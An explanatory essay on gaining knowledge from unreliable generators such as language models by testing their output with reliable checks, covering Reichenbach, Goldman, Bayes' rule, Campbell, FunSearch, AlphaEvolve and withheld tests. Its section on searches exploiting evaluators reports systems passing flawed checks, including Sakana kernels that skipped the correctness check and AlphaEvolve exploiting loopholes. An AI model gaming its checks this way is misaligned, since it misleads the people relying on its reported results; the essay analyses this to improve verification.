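# Knowledge from unreliable generators and reliable checks

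## Finding an answer and showing that it is right

A source that is often wrong can still lead people to knowledge if they test its proposals by a more reliable method before believing them. Scientists have always treated their own hunches this way, and for decades programmers have written search programs that do the same. Language models have made the practice common because they produce proofs, programs and hypotheses much faster than anyone can verify them. A *generator* is a person, search program or language model that proposes candidate answers. A *check* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate without relying on the generator's claim that it is right, and a *checker* is the program, instrument or person that carries out the check.

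Suppose someone asks a language model to write 7,031 as the product of two smaller whole numbers, and the model gets nine in ten such questions wrong. It answers 79 × 89. The person multiplies 79 by 89 on paper, gets 7,031, and now knows that the answer is right. The model's record is still poor, but the person's belief no longer depends on it. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, whereas finding the factors unaided, by dividing 7,031 by each prime number in turn, takes 22 divisions to reach 79.

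### Discovery and justification

The logical empiricist Hans Reichenbach gave finding an answer and showing that it is right their standard names, the context of discovery and the context of justification. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he observed that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating and skips steps that a full argument would need, so no theory of knowledge could both follow it faithfully and be logically complete. He therefore left actual thinking to psychologists and had epistemology, the theory of knowledge, work on a "rational reconstruction", a chain of justifiable steps that could stand in for it. His example was the mathematician who finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another. In the passage that names the two contexts, quoted in Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, Reichenbach held that epistemology is concerned only with constructing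 the context of justification.

Most later philosophers took a simpler lesson from this. On the usual reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, conceiving a theory is separate from determining how well the evidence supports it, and an idea's merit does not depend on how anyone arrived at it. Karl Popper had made a similar distinction in 1934. In two familiar examples, August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and an accident led to penicillin. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, applies the point to machines with an example from knot theory. Neural networks at DeepMind picked out patterns that suggested conjectures, and human mathematicians then proved theorems from them. The theorems were no less valid because nobody could follow the networks' reasoning.

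Critics of the distinction mainly object that finding an answer and justifying it cannot be separated in practice. Thomas Kuhn gave oxygen as an example. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each obtained the gas by heating solids, but Priestley did not recognise it as a new kind of gas. Antoine Lavoisier presented an oxygen theory of combustion in 1777, but he still took the gas for a compound of heat and a "principle of acidity". Kuhn could find no single moment when anyone discovered oxygen; observation, concept and theory developed together over several years. Norwood Hanson argued that when a scientist reasons from a surprising fact to the kind of hypothesis that would explain it, that reasoning is already a good reason to pursue the hypothesis. In mathematics, a person who finds a proof has also found the justification.

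Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) make a version of this complaint about language models in *The Socratic PAUSE*. They accept that generating a claim does nothing to justify it, but they reject a division of labour in which AI discovers and researchers justify afterwards. A speculative mechanism that a model suggests may become the reason for choosing a particular measurement, and a method that it suggests may become the code that analyses the results. The model can therefore influence the check before the researcher carries it out.

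Paul Hoyningen-Huene answered the older critics with a "lean" version of the distinction, in which discovery and justification are two questions that anyone can ask about a claim: how did someone come to accept it, and is it justified? They are not stages, and they need not happen at different times or to different people. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, shows that this is not quite what Reichenbach meant. Reichenbach's rational reconstruction had to keep any logical errors in the scientist's thinking so that the philosopher could expose them in a separate, critical task. Judging that thinking therefore fell outside his "context of justification". The lean version is the useful one here, and Kuhn's history does not undermine it, because the two questions are distinct even though their answers were tangled in the case of oxygen. Celik and Al-Hashimi's worry still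 applies to the lean version, because it concerns how to answer the question about justification. If the generator helped to shape the check, passing it is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems.

### A model's word and a passed check

A person may believe that 7,031 is 79 × 89 because a model said so or because they checked the multiplication. If they rely on the model's word, their belief is as good as the model's record on questions of that kind. Taking a source's word is fine in principle, and although a record of one right answer in ten is poor, 98 in 100 would give a decent reason to believe the model. People constantly take each other's word. Mo argues that they accept explanations from colleagues, whose brains are no easier to read than a neural network, because of social arrangements. An unreliable colleague loses reputation, an institution can punish misconduct, and a doubter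 can ask further questions and expect meaningful answers. Mo holds that AI agents lack all of this. A measured track record partly makes up for the lack, but only for questions like those on which it was measured, and new mathematics or new science is by definition unlike them.

When the belief rests on the multiplication, it doesn't matter whether the numbers 79 and 89 came from a model, a child or a dice roll. This holds only if the check doesn't rely on the generator's word, so a model's statement that it has verified its answer doesn't count. Agreement among several models is better than nothing, but Celik and Al-Hashimi deny that it amounts to independent verification, and the evidence on self-checking supports them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a test of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves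 but caught the same errors when these were presented as coming from outside.

Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?* helps explain why passing the check makes such a difference. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified when it is produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to yield true beliefs, as eyesight in good light does and wishful thinking does not. Philosophers call this view process reliabilism. On this view, a belief that began with a model that errs nine times in ten can still be justified if the believer accepts only answers that pass a check. The process that produces her beliefs then includes both asking the model and checking its answers, and its reliability is the share of truths among the answers that pass. That share depends on both the generator and the check, so it can change if the candidates get worse or the check becomes laxer.

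A long-standing difficulty for Goldman's theory is that the process behind any belief fits many descriptions, such as "asking a machine" or "asking this model about factors", each with its own reliability. The difficulty is milder here because the person's own policy fixes most of the description by specifying the generator, the kind of question and the check. Computer scientists have independently come to evaluate the same combination. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines the gain from a verifier as the share of right answers among those it accepts minus the share of right answers that the solver produces unaided, so the gain depends on both the solver and the verifier.

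On Goldman's account, the believer does not have to know how reliable the generator and the check are together. But anyone who has to defend the belief to somebody else needs to know this at least roughly, which requires some numbers.

### The chance that an accepted candidate is right

Let *p* be the share of the generator's candidates that are right. Let *a* be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong candidates that the check passes, and *b* the false-reject rate, the share of right candidates that it rejects. In the factoring example, a false reject is much more likely than a false accept. A slip in multiplying 79 by 89 would almost always give a number other than 7,031, and the person would then reject a right answer. A wrong answer would pass only if a slip happened to give exactly 7,031.

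Take one candidate at random. The chance that it is right and passes is *p*(1 − *b*). The chance that it is wrong and passes is (1 − *p*)*a*. Everything that passes falls under one of these two heads, so the chance that a candidate is right, given that it passed, is

P(right | accepted) = *p*(1 − *b*) / ( *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* ).

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose a generator proposes 100,000 candidates and only 1% of them are right (*p* = 0.01), so 1,000 are right and 99,000 are wrong. The check rejects a tenth of the right ones (*b* = 0.1) and passes the other 900. If it also passes 5% of the wrong ones (*a* = 0.05), 4,950 wrong candidates get through, and only about 15% of the 5,850 accepted candidates are right. If the check instead passes only one wrong candidate in 10,000 (*a* = 0.0001), about ten wrong ones get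 through, and an accepted candidate from the same generator is right about 99% of the time.

Han expresses the same relation as odds, which are easier for mental arithmetic. After a candidate passes the check, the odds that it is right are the odds before the check multiplied by (1 − *b*)/*a*. With the lax check that factor is 18, which raises odds of 1 to 99 only to 18 to 99. With the strict check the factor is 9,000.

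The quality of the generator still matters even with a good check. With *b* held at 0.1, an accepted candidate has the following chances of being right.

| Share of right candidates (*p*) | *a* = 0.05 | *a* = 0.001 | *a* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 8% | 47% |

With the strict check in the right-hand column, a generator that is right once in a hundred times is nearly as good a source of belief as one that is right half the time. But if the generator is right only once in 10,000 times, an accepted candidate is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The quality of the generator stops mattering only as *a* approaches zero, because at zero every candidate that passes is right. With any other check, *a* has to be small compared with *p* for an accepted candidate to be reliable. To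 reach 99% confidence with *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the check may pass no more than about one in every 11,000 wrong candidates.

In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) model a system that generates candidates, keeps those that a verifier accepts and retrains on them. They derive a bound of the same form on the false-accept rate that the system can tolerate. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new correct candidates become rarer and the tolerable rate falls, so a check that was safe at the start can later admit more errors than discoveries. They call this the contamination trap. It is worse for this system than for a person who just records the accepted results, because the system also retrains on the errors.

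The same caution applies to a single set of questions of mixed difficulty. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves a problem from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average, but almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. Using *p* = 0.27 in the formula for one of those 44 would greatly overestimate the chance that a passing answer is correct. The value of *p* should be the generator's success rate on the question at hand, so a passing answer to a question much harder than those the generator usually solves deserves more suspicion than the average suggests. More attempts do not help by themselves, because Iyengar's version of the formula gives a ceiling that more candidates bring closer but do not raise.

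The false-reject rate has little effect on how far one can trust an accepted answer, compared with *a*. In the worked example with the lax check, eliminating false rejects would raise the chance that an accepted candidate is right from about 15% to about 17%. With the strict check, rejecting half of all right candidates instead of a tenth would lower it from 98.9% to 98.1%. False rejects waste time, since the generator has to produce the answer again. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives an example. A widely used program for scoring models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, looks by default for the words "The answer is" followed by a number, and it marks many right answers wrong because they phrase the result differently. This is a nuisance for anyone comparing models, but it does little harm to someone who only wants right answers and has plenty of candidates.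 *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) recommends this trade when candidates are plentiful, letting a verifier miss some right ones if its acceptances are highly reliable. The trade is bad when right candidates are so rare that the generator may never produce another, or when people take a rejection as proof that an answer is wrong.

### What a check needs

A check needs a correct specification and a low false-accept rate on the candidates this particular generator produces. Someone must also have the resources to run it.

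The *specification* is the exact statement of what a candidate must satisfy to count as right. The formula assumes there is one, because "right" and "wrong" have no meaning in it otherwise. Suppose that the person with the factoring question had left the check to a program that multiplies two whole numbers and compares the product with 7,031. It would correctly pass 1 × 7,031 by that test, but the person wanted two *smaller* numbers. Measured against the intended question, such a check may have a high false-accept rate even if it applies its own test perfectly, and multiplying more carefully will not lower that rate. Celik and Al-Hashimi make the corresponding point about Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A successful check establishes that the conclusion follows from the formal statement and its definitions, but mathematicians still have to judge whether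 these capture the problem they had in mind. Outside mathematics the difficulty often starts earlier, because a single answer from a model may mix a factual statement, a recommendation about method and a speculative explanation. Each needs a different check, and confirming the factual statement does not confirm the speculation.

The false-accept rate *a* is also hard to pin down, because it depends on the generator as well as the check. Han insists that it must be measured on the generator's own errors. A checker may be excellent at catching random mistakes and still miss those that this generator tends to make, especially if both are language models with similar training. There is also evidence that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. Iyengar finds, on three collections of programming problems, that false-accept rates rise with the ability of the model that writes the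 programs, though for verifiers that give a score the effect comes from where one sets the pass mark. A better generator therefore raises *p*, but the benefit may be offset by a rise in *a*. The problem can be worse if the generator sees the verdicts and adjusts to them. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that such a generator can search for exactly those wrong candidates that the check lets through, so a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances. This supports the old objection to Reichenbach that how a claim came about bears on whether it is justified, since the claim's origin affects both *p* and *a*, and therefore whether a pass justifies it.

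One way to reduce false accepts is to run the check several times and believe only what passes every time. This works well if the runs err independently. Han models a check that passes every right answer and, on average, 30% of wrong ones, applied to candidates of which half are right. One pass gives 77% confidence that a candidate is right, and five independent passes would give 99.8%. But some errors are harder to catch than others, and those are more likely to survive the first run. With a moderate correlation between verdicts on the same wrong answer (0.3 in Han's example), the second run passes about half of the surviving errors instead of 30%, and confidence after five passes is 95.3%. The chance of error is then about twenty times what it would be if the runs were independent. Han's figures come from a mathematical model, but Iyengar tested real judges. About a third of the wrong answers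 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of the eight language models that judged them.

If a check has a blind spot, a kind of error that it always passes, repeating it can raise confidence only so far. Suppose that 1% of wrong candidates fall in the blind spot and that *p* is again 0.01. By Han's formula, no number of repeated passes can then lift confidence much above 50%. A different kind of check, such as a calculation, a test by execution or an outside source, does help, because its errors have no reason to coincide with those of the first. Reichenbach gives an example of this approach, quoted by Richardson, in which an engineer sees an unexpected rise of current in a vacuum tube. Before believing in a new effect, the engineer goes over the wires and batteries and then puts in another tube whose behaviour he already knows, to find out whether his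 apparatus would report an effect when there is none.

The last consideration is how much checking is needed, which depends on the generator as well as the check. Even with a perfect check, someone has to work through the wrong candidates to reach a right one, and the average number of checks for each right answer accepted is 1/(*p*(1 − *b*)). With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, that is 111. If each check takes a second, the wait is under two minutes. If each takes a week in a laboratory, the wait is more than two years, though a generator that was right one time in ten instead of one in a hundred would shorten it to eleven weeks. A poor generator is therefore a serious obstacle when checks are slow, but not when they take almost no time, whatever the false-accept rate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, draws a similar distinction. When a target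 has an exact check that is easy to run, the main difficulty is proposing candidates. Most of science has no such check, and the slow step there is finding out whether a proposed idea is correct, new and worth pursuing.

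## Generate and test, from Popper and Campbell to programs written by language models

If a check can supply the justification, a method for gaining knowledge needs only candidates and a way to reject the bad ones. Philosophers and psychologists worked on this idea long before language models existed. They largely agreed about rejecting bad candidates but disagreed about whether any method can produce new ideas.

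### Conjecture, refutation and blind variation

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Karl Popper described science as a series of guesses and attempts to show that the guesses are wrong. A scientist proposes a theory, deduces a prediction that an experiment could contradict, and runs the experiment. A failed prediction counts against the theory, but in Popper's view a successful one does not make it more probable, because a universal law covers endless cases that nobody has examined. Such an experiment is a *one-sided check*, meaning one that can either refute a claim or confirm it, but not both. By contrast, multiplying 79 by 89 can confirm or refute the claim that their product is 7,031.

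Popper wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that inventing a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor is open to it. Like Reichenbach, he left the study of invention to psychologists. Philosophers call this view, that nobody can write down rules that turn data into new theories, the "discovery machine objection."

The American psychologist Donald Campbell agreed that no such machine exists, but he had a theory of how new ideas arise. In a 1960 paper he argued that every real gain in knowledge comes from *blind variation and selective retention*, and he restated the argument in his last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Campbell, 1997). The process needs ways to introduce variations, select among them consistently, and preserve and reproduce the selected ones. Campbell saw it at work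 in natural selection, in an animal learning by trial and error, and in a physicist thinking. His reason for calling the variation blind is almost purely logical. A step adds little if someone could have foreseen its success, because they already had at least part of the knowledge. Nobody could have foreseen the result of a step that went beyond what anyone knew, so the successful attempts began as blindly as the failures.

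A search can be blind without being random. A person feeling for a light switch in a dark room may sweep the wall methodically from left to right, but the search is still blind because no touch is more likely than another to land on the switch. The 1960 paper set three conditions for blindness. The variations must be independent of the circumstances in which they occur. A correct trial must be no more likely than an incorrect one to come at any given point. A trial that follows an error must not use the direction of that error to correct it.

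Most human problem-solving looks nothing like this, as Campbell knew. People know, for example, that light switches tend to be near doors. He explained such shortcuts with a nested hierarchy, which his 1974 essay *Evolutionary Epistemology* set out in ten levels, from the movements of single-celled animals up to science. At each level, stored knowledge stands in for trials that would otherwise be slow or dangerous. A blind person's cane hits the kerb before their foot does, and a ship's radar detects an obstacle before the ship hits it. Campbell called such a stand-in a *vicarious selector*. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, describes it as comparing new trials with memory before the environment tests them. Campbell added that each shortcut came from earlier blind variation, and that each still involves some blind search, though that search is faster or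 safer.

On this theory, accurate beliefs come from the processes that weed out errors, not from the competence of whatever produced the variations. Campbell did not claim, however, that selection always leads to truth. He noticed that the scheme of variation, selection and reproduction fitted the country churches his relatives attended as well as it fitted physics. Beliefs can survive because they hold a group together. Selection yields knowledge only to the extent that beliefs survive because they fit the facts, and in science many other pressures also affect which beliefs survive.

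### Search as a logic of discovery

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, reached a similar scheme by writing programs. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (Newell and Simon, 1976), they defined a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of possible solutions, and solving it as generating something that passes the test. Having a test doesn't guarantee a good generator. In chess the test for checkmate is simple, but no known generator produces only winning moves, so players and programs generate ordinary moves and judge them by rough and often mistaken measures. Since any real system can try only a limited number of candidates, Newell and Simon considered a system intelligent if it tends to generate actual solutions early.

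Simon had already used this against Popper in a 1973 paper, *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* He conceded that no procedure guarantees a discovery, but argued that some ways of searching find solutions faster than others, and that we can study which ones do and recommend them. Rules of thumb that shorten a search are called *heuristics*, and for Simon a tested set of them counted as a logic of discovery. He also distinguished finding a pattern in existing data from claiming that the pattern will hold in new data, so his argument did not depend on solving the old problem of justifying predictions. A program called BACON later supported his case. Given the planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods, it formed products and ratios of the numbers, looked for combinations that stayed constant, and arrived at Kepler's third law.

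BACON achieved less than it seems to have, because people had already decided which data were relevant and what form of law to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such programs could not make those decisions themselves. Simon was right that one can compare and improve methods of generating theories, but Popper's narrower point, that none of them produces new theories by rule, still holds.

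Campbell's own answer to Simon concerned the Logic Theorist, a program that Newell and Simon had built with Cliff Shaw in the 1950s to prove theorems. One of its heuristics was to keep any transformation that made a formula more similar to the target formula. In passages quoted by the blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), Campbell called this rule a partial truth that somebody had already achieved. It cuts the search enormously, but it also rules out roundabout proofs that first lead away from the goal. In his view, anything new in a proof had to come from blindly generating alternatives within the space that the rule left open. The post is part of an argument between two readers of Campbell. One thinks a heuristic is itself blind whenever it might fail, while the other thinks only the search inside the narrowed space is blind. The quoted passages fit the second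 reading better.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Language models provided a new kind of generator for this scheme. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, was the first well-known system to combine a language model with evolutionary search and make a new mathematical discovery. Its best-known problem is to find the largest cap set, a collection of points with no three in a line. Each point has eight coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and the coordinates wrap round so that 0 follows 2.

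FunSearch uses two pieces of handwritten code. One builds a cap set by adding points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The other is an *evaluator*, a program that scores candidates during a search. Here the score is the size of the cap set. The language model writes only the short function that assigns priorities. The search runs as a loop.

1. The system picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the worse one first.
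2. The model writes what it takes to be the next version in the series.
3. The evaluator runs the new function. It discards any that crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid set, and scores the rest.
4. The database stores the survivors, and the loop starts again.

The database keeps several separate populations of programs so that one early success doesn't take over. From time to time it empties the worst half of the populations and restarts each with a good program from one of the others. After about a million samples, most of them useless, FunSearch found a function that builds a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Anyone can check the result without knowing how the function works. For any two points, exactly one third point completes a line, so the checker only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. This proves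 that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that it is the largest possible.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, follows the same loop on a larger scale. It uses stronger models, edits programs of hundreds of lines by replacing passages in them, and runs tests that need little computation before those that need more. It needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. In the earlier formula, better models raised *p*, the share of right candidates.

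AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, or tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers and, like Strassen's, can be applied to blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving grows with size.

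Every method of this kind has the same form. Call the 16 entries of the first matrix *a*₁ to *a*₁₆, those of the second *b*₁ to *b*₁₆ and those of the product *c*₁ to *c*₁₆. Each of the 48 multiplications takes a weighted sum of the *a*'s times a weighted sum of the *b*'s:

*m*ᵣ = (Σᵢ *u*ᵣᵢ *a*ᵢ)(Σⱼ *v*ᵣⱼ *b*ⱼ), for *r* = 1 to 48.

Each entry of the product is then a weighted sum of the results, *c*ₖ = Σᵣ *w*ᵣₖ *m*ᵣ. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the term *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ appears in *c*ₖ with the coefficient

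Σᵣ *u*ᵣᵢ *v*ᵣⱼ *w*ᵣₖ.

The definition of matrix multiplication requires that coefficient to be 1 if *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ is one of the four products that make up *c*ₖ, and 0 otherwise. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 such equations, of which 64 have a 1 on the right. If all of them hold, the method is correct for every pair of matrices. A computer can check them all in a fraction of a second.

The model improved a numerical optimiser, which then found the weights for the 48 multiplications. The optimiser worked with rounded decimals, so at first the equations held only approximately. Rounding the weights to whole and half numbers made an exact check possible, and once that check had passed, nobody needed to trust the model or the optimiser. The check does not show that 47 multiplications are too few, or that the method runs faster on a real machine. Within weeks Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and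 Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications and no complex numbers, which readers can check in the same way.

### A search without a score

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a search that had no such evaluator. The Riemann zeta function describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, holds that all of the function's relevant zeros lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. An unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

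Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried about 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over about a day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, separate copies of the model that each received a written task. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, each a word or part of a word.

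A longer account, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs, sorts the 60 launches by outcome. Of these, 30 were attempts at the hypothesis that failed or went unused, 13 checked other agents' claims, and 2 supplied the core of the proof. These numbers do not fit well with Scientific American's report that the model quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a similar question. The new bound came out of attempts at the hypothesis that continued into the second day.

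No program can score a half-finished idea in number theory, so most research tasks came with a control case, a function that resembles zeta but for which the corresponding hypothesis is known to be false. Any argument that worked equally well for the control had to contain a mistake. Further copies of Claude refereed each claimed theorem, with instructions to find the error and no access to one another's reports. Two of them independently found a false premise in the first major claim, and one of these proposed the repair that the paper adopted. A referee of the later two-thirds claim was at least 99% confident in its central lemma but put the chance that the whole result held at only about 40%. When the draft was finished, the coordinating model concluded that a person should read it next.

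That was a sensible conclusion, given how often models accept the same wrong answers. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof, and Anthropic thanks two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, for examining the paper at short notice. Claude and another Anthropic employee also produced a Lean version that passes a standard validation tool. The referees gave experts good reason to look at the proof, but the reason to believe the bound is the checking that the experts and Lean did afterwards.

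### Whether a model's proposals are blind

The proposals in these searches are not blind under a strict reading of Campbell's 1960 conditions. A model's output depends heavily on the problem in the prompt. FunSearch shows the model two earlier programs in order of merit and prompts it to continue in the same direction, which is the use of past error that Campbell excluded. Training also measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the model to reduce it. Better models need fewer samples, which would not be the case if their proposals were strictly blind.

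Campbell's theory can accommodate this. Everything that guides the model is stored knowledge, taken from text by people who learned through long trial and error, so the model is a vicarious selector on a very large scale. Where that knowledge runs out, its next step is as blind as anyone else's. The zeta logs, in which the coordinating model wrote down its forecasts before the agents reported, give this some support. The coordinator asked one agent to limit the number of zeros off the line by bounding a certain quantity from above. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) records that, in three and a half hours, the agent found that this approach failed and used the same object in the opposite way, to claim that at least half the zeros lie on the line. The coordinator also recommended a direction for the next step, but the successful inequality again came from elsewhere.

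Still, both tasks pointed to the right mathematical object. Two useful results from 60 launches is a poor rate, but picking formulas at random wouldn't achieve it. It makes more sense to treat blindness as a matter of degree, as the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2013) does in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*. He describes an idea by the probability that someone will come up with it, its eventual usefulness, and how much that person knows about its usefulness in advance. We can measure a model's advance knowledge by having it forecast which of its proposals will pass and checking how often it is right. The forecasts should be fairly good on familiar programming tasks, but in the zeta search they were bad at the decisive moments.

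Gabora (2013) rejects Campbell's scheme for human creativity on other grounds. She argues that each sketch for Picasso's *Guernica* changed the standards by which he judged the next, so the sketches never competed as members of one generation. This objection doesn't apply to FunSearch, because its evaluator stays the same throughout. It partly applies to the zeta search, because one agent's negative result became the next agent's starting point and the target moved from the whole hypothesis to a half and then to two thirds.

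Who is right matters little for justification. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* notes that eliminating bad trials works whether or not foreknowledge guided them, so trials can be blind but perhaps don't have to be. Guidance raises *p*, which reduces the checking needed, but it can also steer a search towards cases that an imperfect check gets wrong.

### When the search exploits its evaluator

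An evaluator's score reflects both the candidate's quality and the evaluator's own errors. A search keeps whatever scores highest, without separating the two. The longer it runs, the more likely it is to find a candidate whose score is mostly error.

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and evolve CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Readers who reran them soon found that one with an advertised speed-up of 150 times was about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The evaluator first computed the right answer with trusted code, and that answer could remain in the memory where the new kernel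 was supposed to write its own, so a kernel that did none of the work could appear correct. Such a kernel would also be extremely fast, so the search for speed favoured kernels that the test wrongly passed.

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner met the same problem when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Their paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), reports that it would exploit loopholes in a carelessly written evaluator. Some evaluators tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. If a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks only a thousand points, the search can end with a function that dips below zero between them. Evaluators that relied on the opinion of a cheap language model were also vulnerable. Proof checkers are much harder to exploit, though the false disproof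 of the Collatz conjecture got past two of them.

Campbell had given a rule for such cases when discussing radar. Detail in an echo makes it more plausible that an aeroplane is out there, unless the workings of the radar set could explain the same detail. We should likewise ask whether the workings of the evaluator could explain a speed-up of 150 times. Sometimes a flaw in the evaluator can be removed altogether, by replacing rounded decimals with exact arithmetic, or a thousand samples with a proof that a function is positive on whole intervals. The 4,096 equations for matrix multiplication leave a search nothing to exploit, because they cover the entire claim. Most evaluators test only a sample of cases, and the usual remedy is to keep some cases back from the search.

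### Withheld tests

Suppose 1,000 programs each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by guessing. Their average score is 50, but the best will probably get about 66. Someone who saw only the winner would be impressed, since a guesser picked in advance scores that high about once in 1,000 tries. With a million guessing programs, the best gets about 74. On 100 new questions the winner drops to around 50, because it was selected for luck on the old ones.

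A *withheld test* is a set of cases kept from the search and run once, after the search has ended. EPOCH, an October 2026 system descended from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, requires one. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *EPOCH*, argue that existing systems promote fragile candidates to discoveries because nobody governs how the scores are interpreted. EPOCH starts each task with a contract that states which checks apply and how much a result may claim. It then tries to refute its own candidates and admits only those that pass, counting "unresolved" as a failure. After the search, it freezes the final program and runs the withheld test.

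On 12 tasks that ask for faster algorithms, EPOCH averaged 0.65 during development. AdaEvolve, another evolutionary system of 2026, came second with 0.53. Guo and colleagues then ran frozen programs for seven of the tasks on 32 unused inputs. EPOCH still had a higher average than all four rivals, but its lead over AdaEvolve was only 0.04. The two leads come from different sets of programs, so the difference between them does not measure how much of the original lead was luck. On one task, factorising a matrix into parts without negative entries, EPOCH had made one of its largest gains in development but fell behind by 0.27 on the unused inputs.

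A withheld test remains an independent check only while its results don't influence the search. If a developer runs it, dislikes the result, changes the search and runs it again, the test has become part of the evaluator. *The reusable holdout* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, demonstrated how quickly this happens. They generated data with 10,000 variables and attached labels at random, so that no rule could predict the labels better than a coin toss. A simulated analyst then followed steps that careful researchers use every day. It looked for variables that seemed related to the labels in the training data, kept those that showed the same relationship in the withheld data, and built a prediction rule from the strongest. The rule appeared to be right more than 60% of the time when measured on the same withheld data, but it was right only half the time on fresh data.

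Their remedy puts a program between the analyst and the withheld data. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a certain rule is, and the program computes the answer on both the training data and the withheld data. If the two answers are close, it returns only the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the withheld cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the withheld answer with some random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold so that nobody can find the withheld values by probing it. Each disagreement uses up part of a budget, and once the budget is gone the analyst needs new data. The same simulated analyst no longer mistook chance for a discovery when using this program. An evolutionary search that reads a score after every candidate is in the same position as the analyst but asks many more questions.

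New cases do not expose every flaw, however. Some Sakana kernels returned an answer left over in memory. They would have done the same on new inputs, because the evaluator would still have computed the right answer first and left it in the same place. Someone had to measure the kernels with different code to catch them. EPOCH's protocol allows a second implementation to rebuild the meaning of a test instead of running the same checker again.

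## The Jacobian conjecture: a counterexample anyone can check

A short calculation can fully verify some answers, so they need no withheld test. One example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that a mathematician working with a language model produced in July 2026. A patient reader can confirm it with pencil and paper.

### What the conjecture claimed

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map sends each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*, that is, sums of terms like 3*x*²*y*. Each of the three new coordinates changes at some rate with each of the three old ones, and these nine rates, called partial derivatives, describe how the map behaves near a point. A standard formula combines them into a single number, the Jacobian determinant. If the determinant is nonzero at a point, the map sends different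 points close enough to it to different places, but if it is zero, the map may fold or crush space there.

According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, describes this as the claim that a locally invertible map is also globally invertible. This is false for maps in general. For example, wrapping an endless line round a circle keeps neighbouring points apart but sends points a full turn apart to the same place. If the conjecture were true, no polynomial map with a constant non-zero determinant would send two different points to the same place.

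Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Several people announced proofs, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but every proof contained a subtle error, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts.

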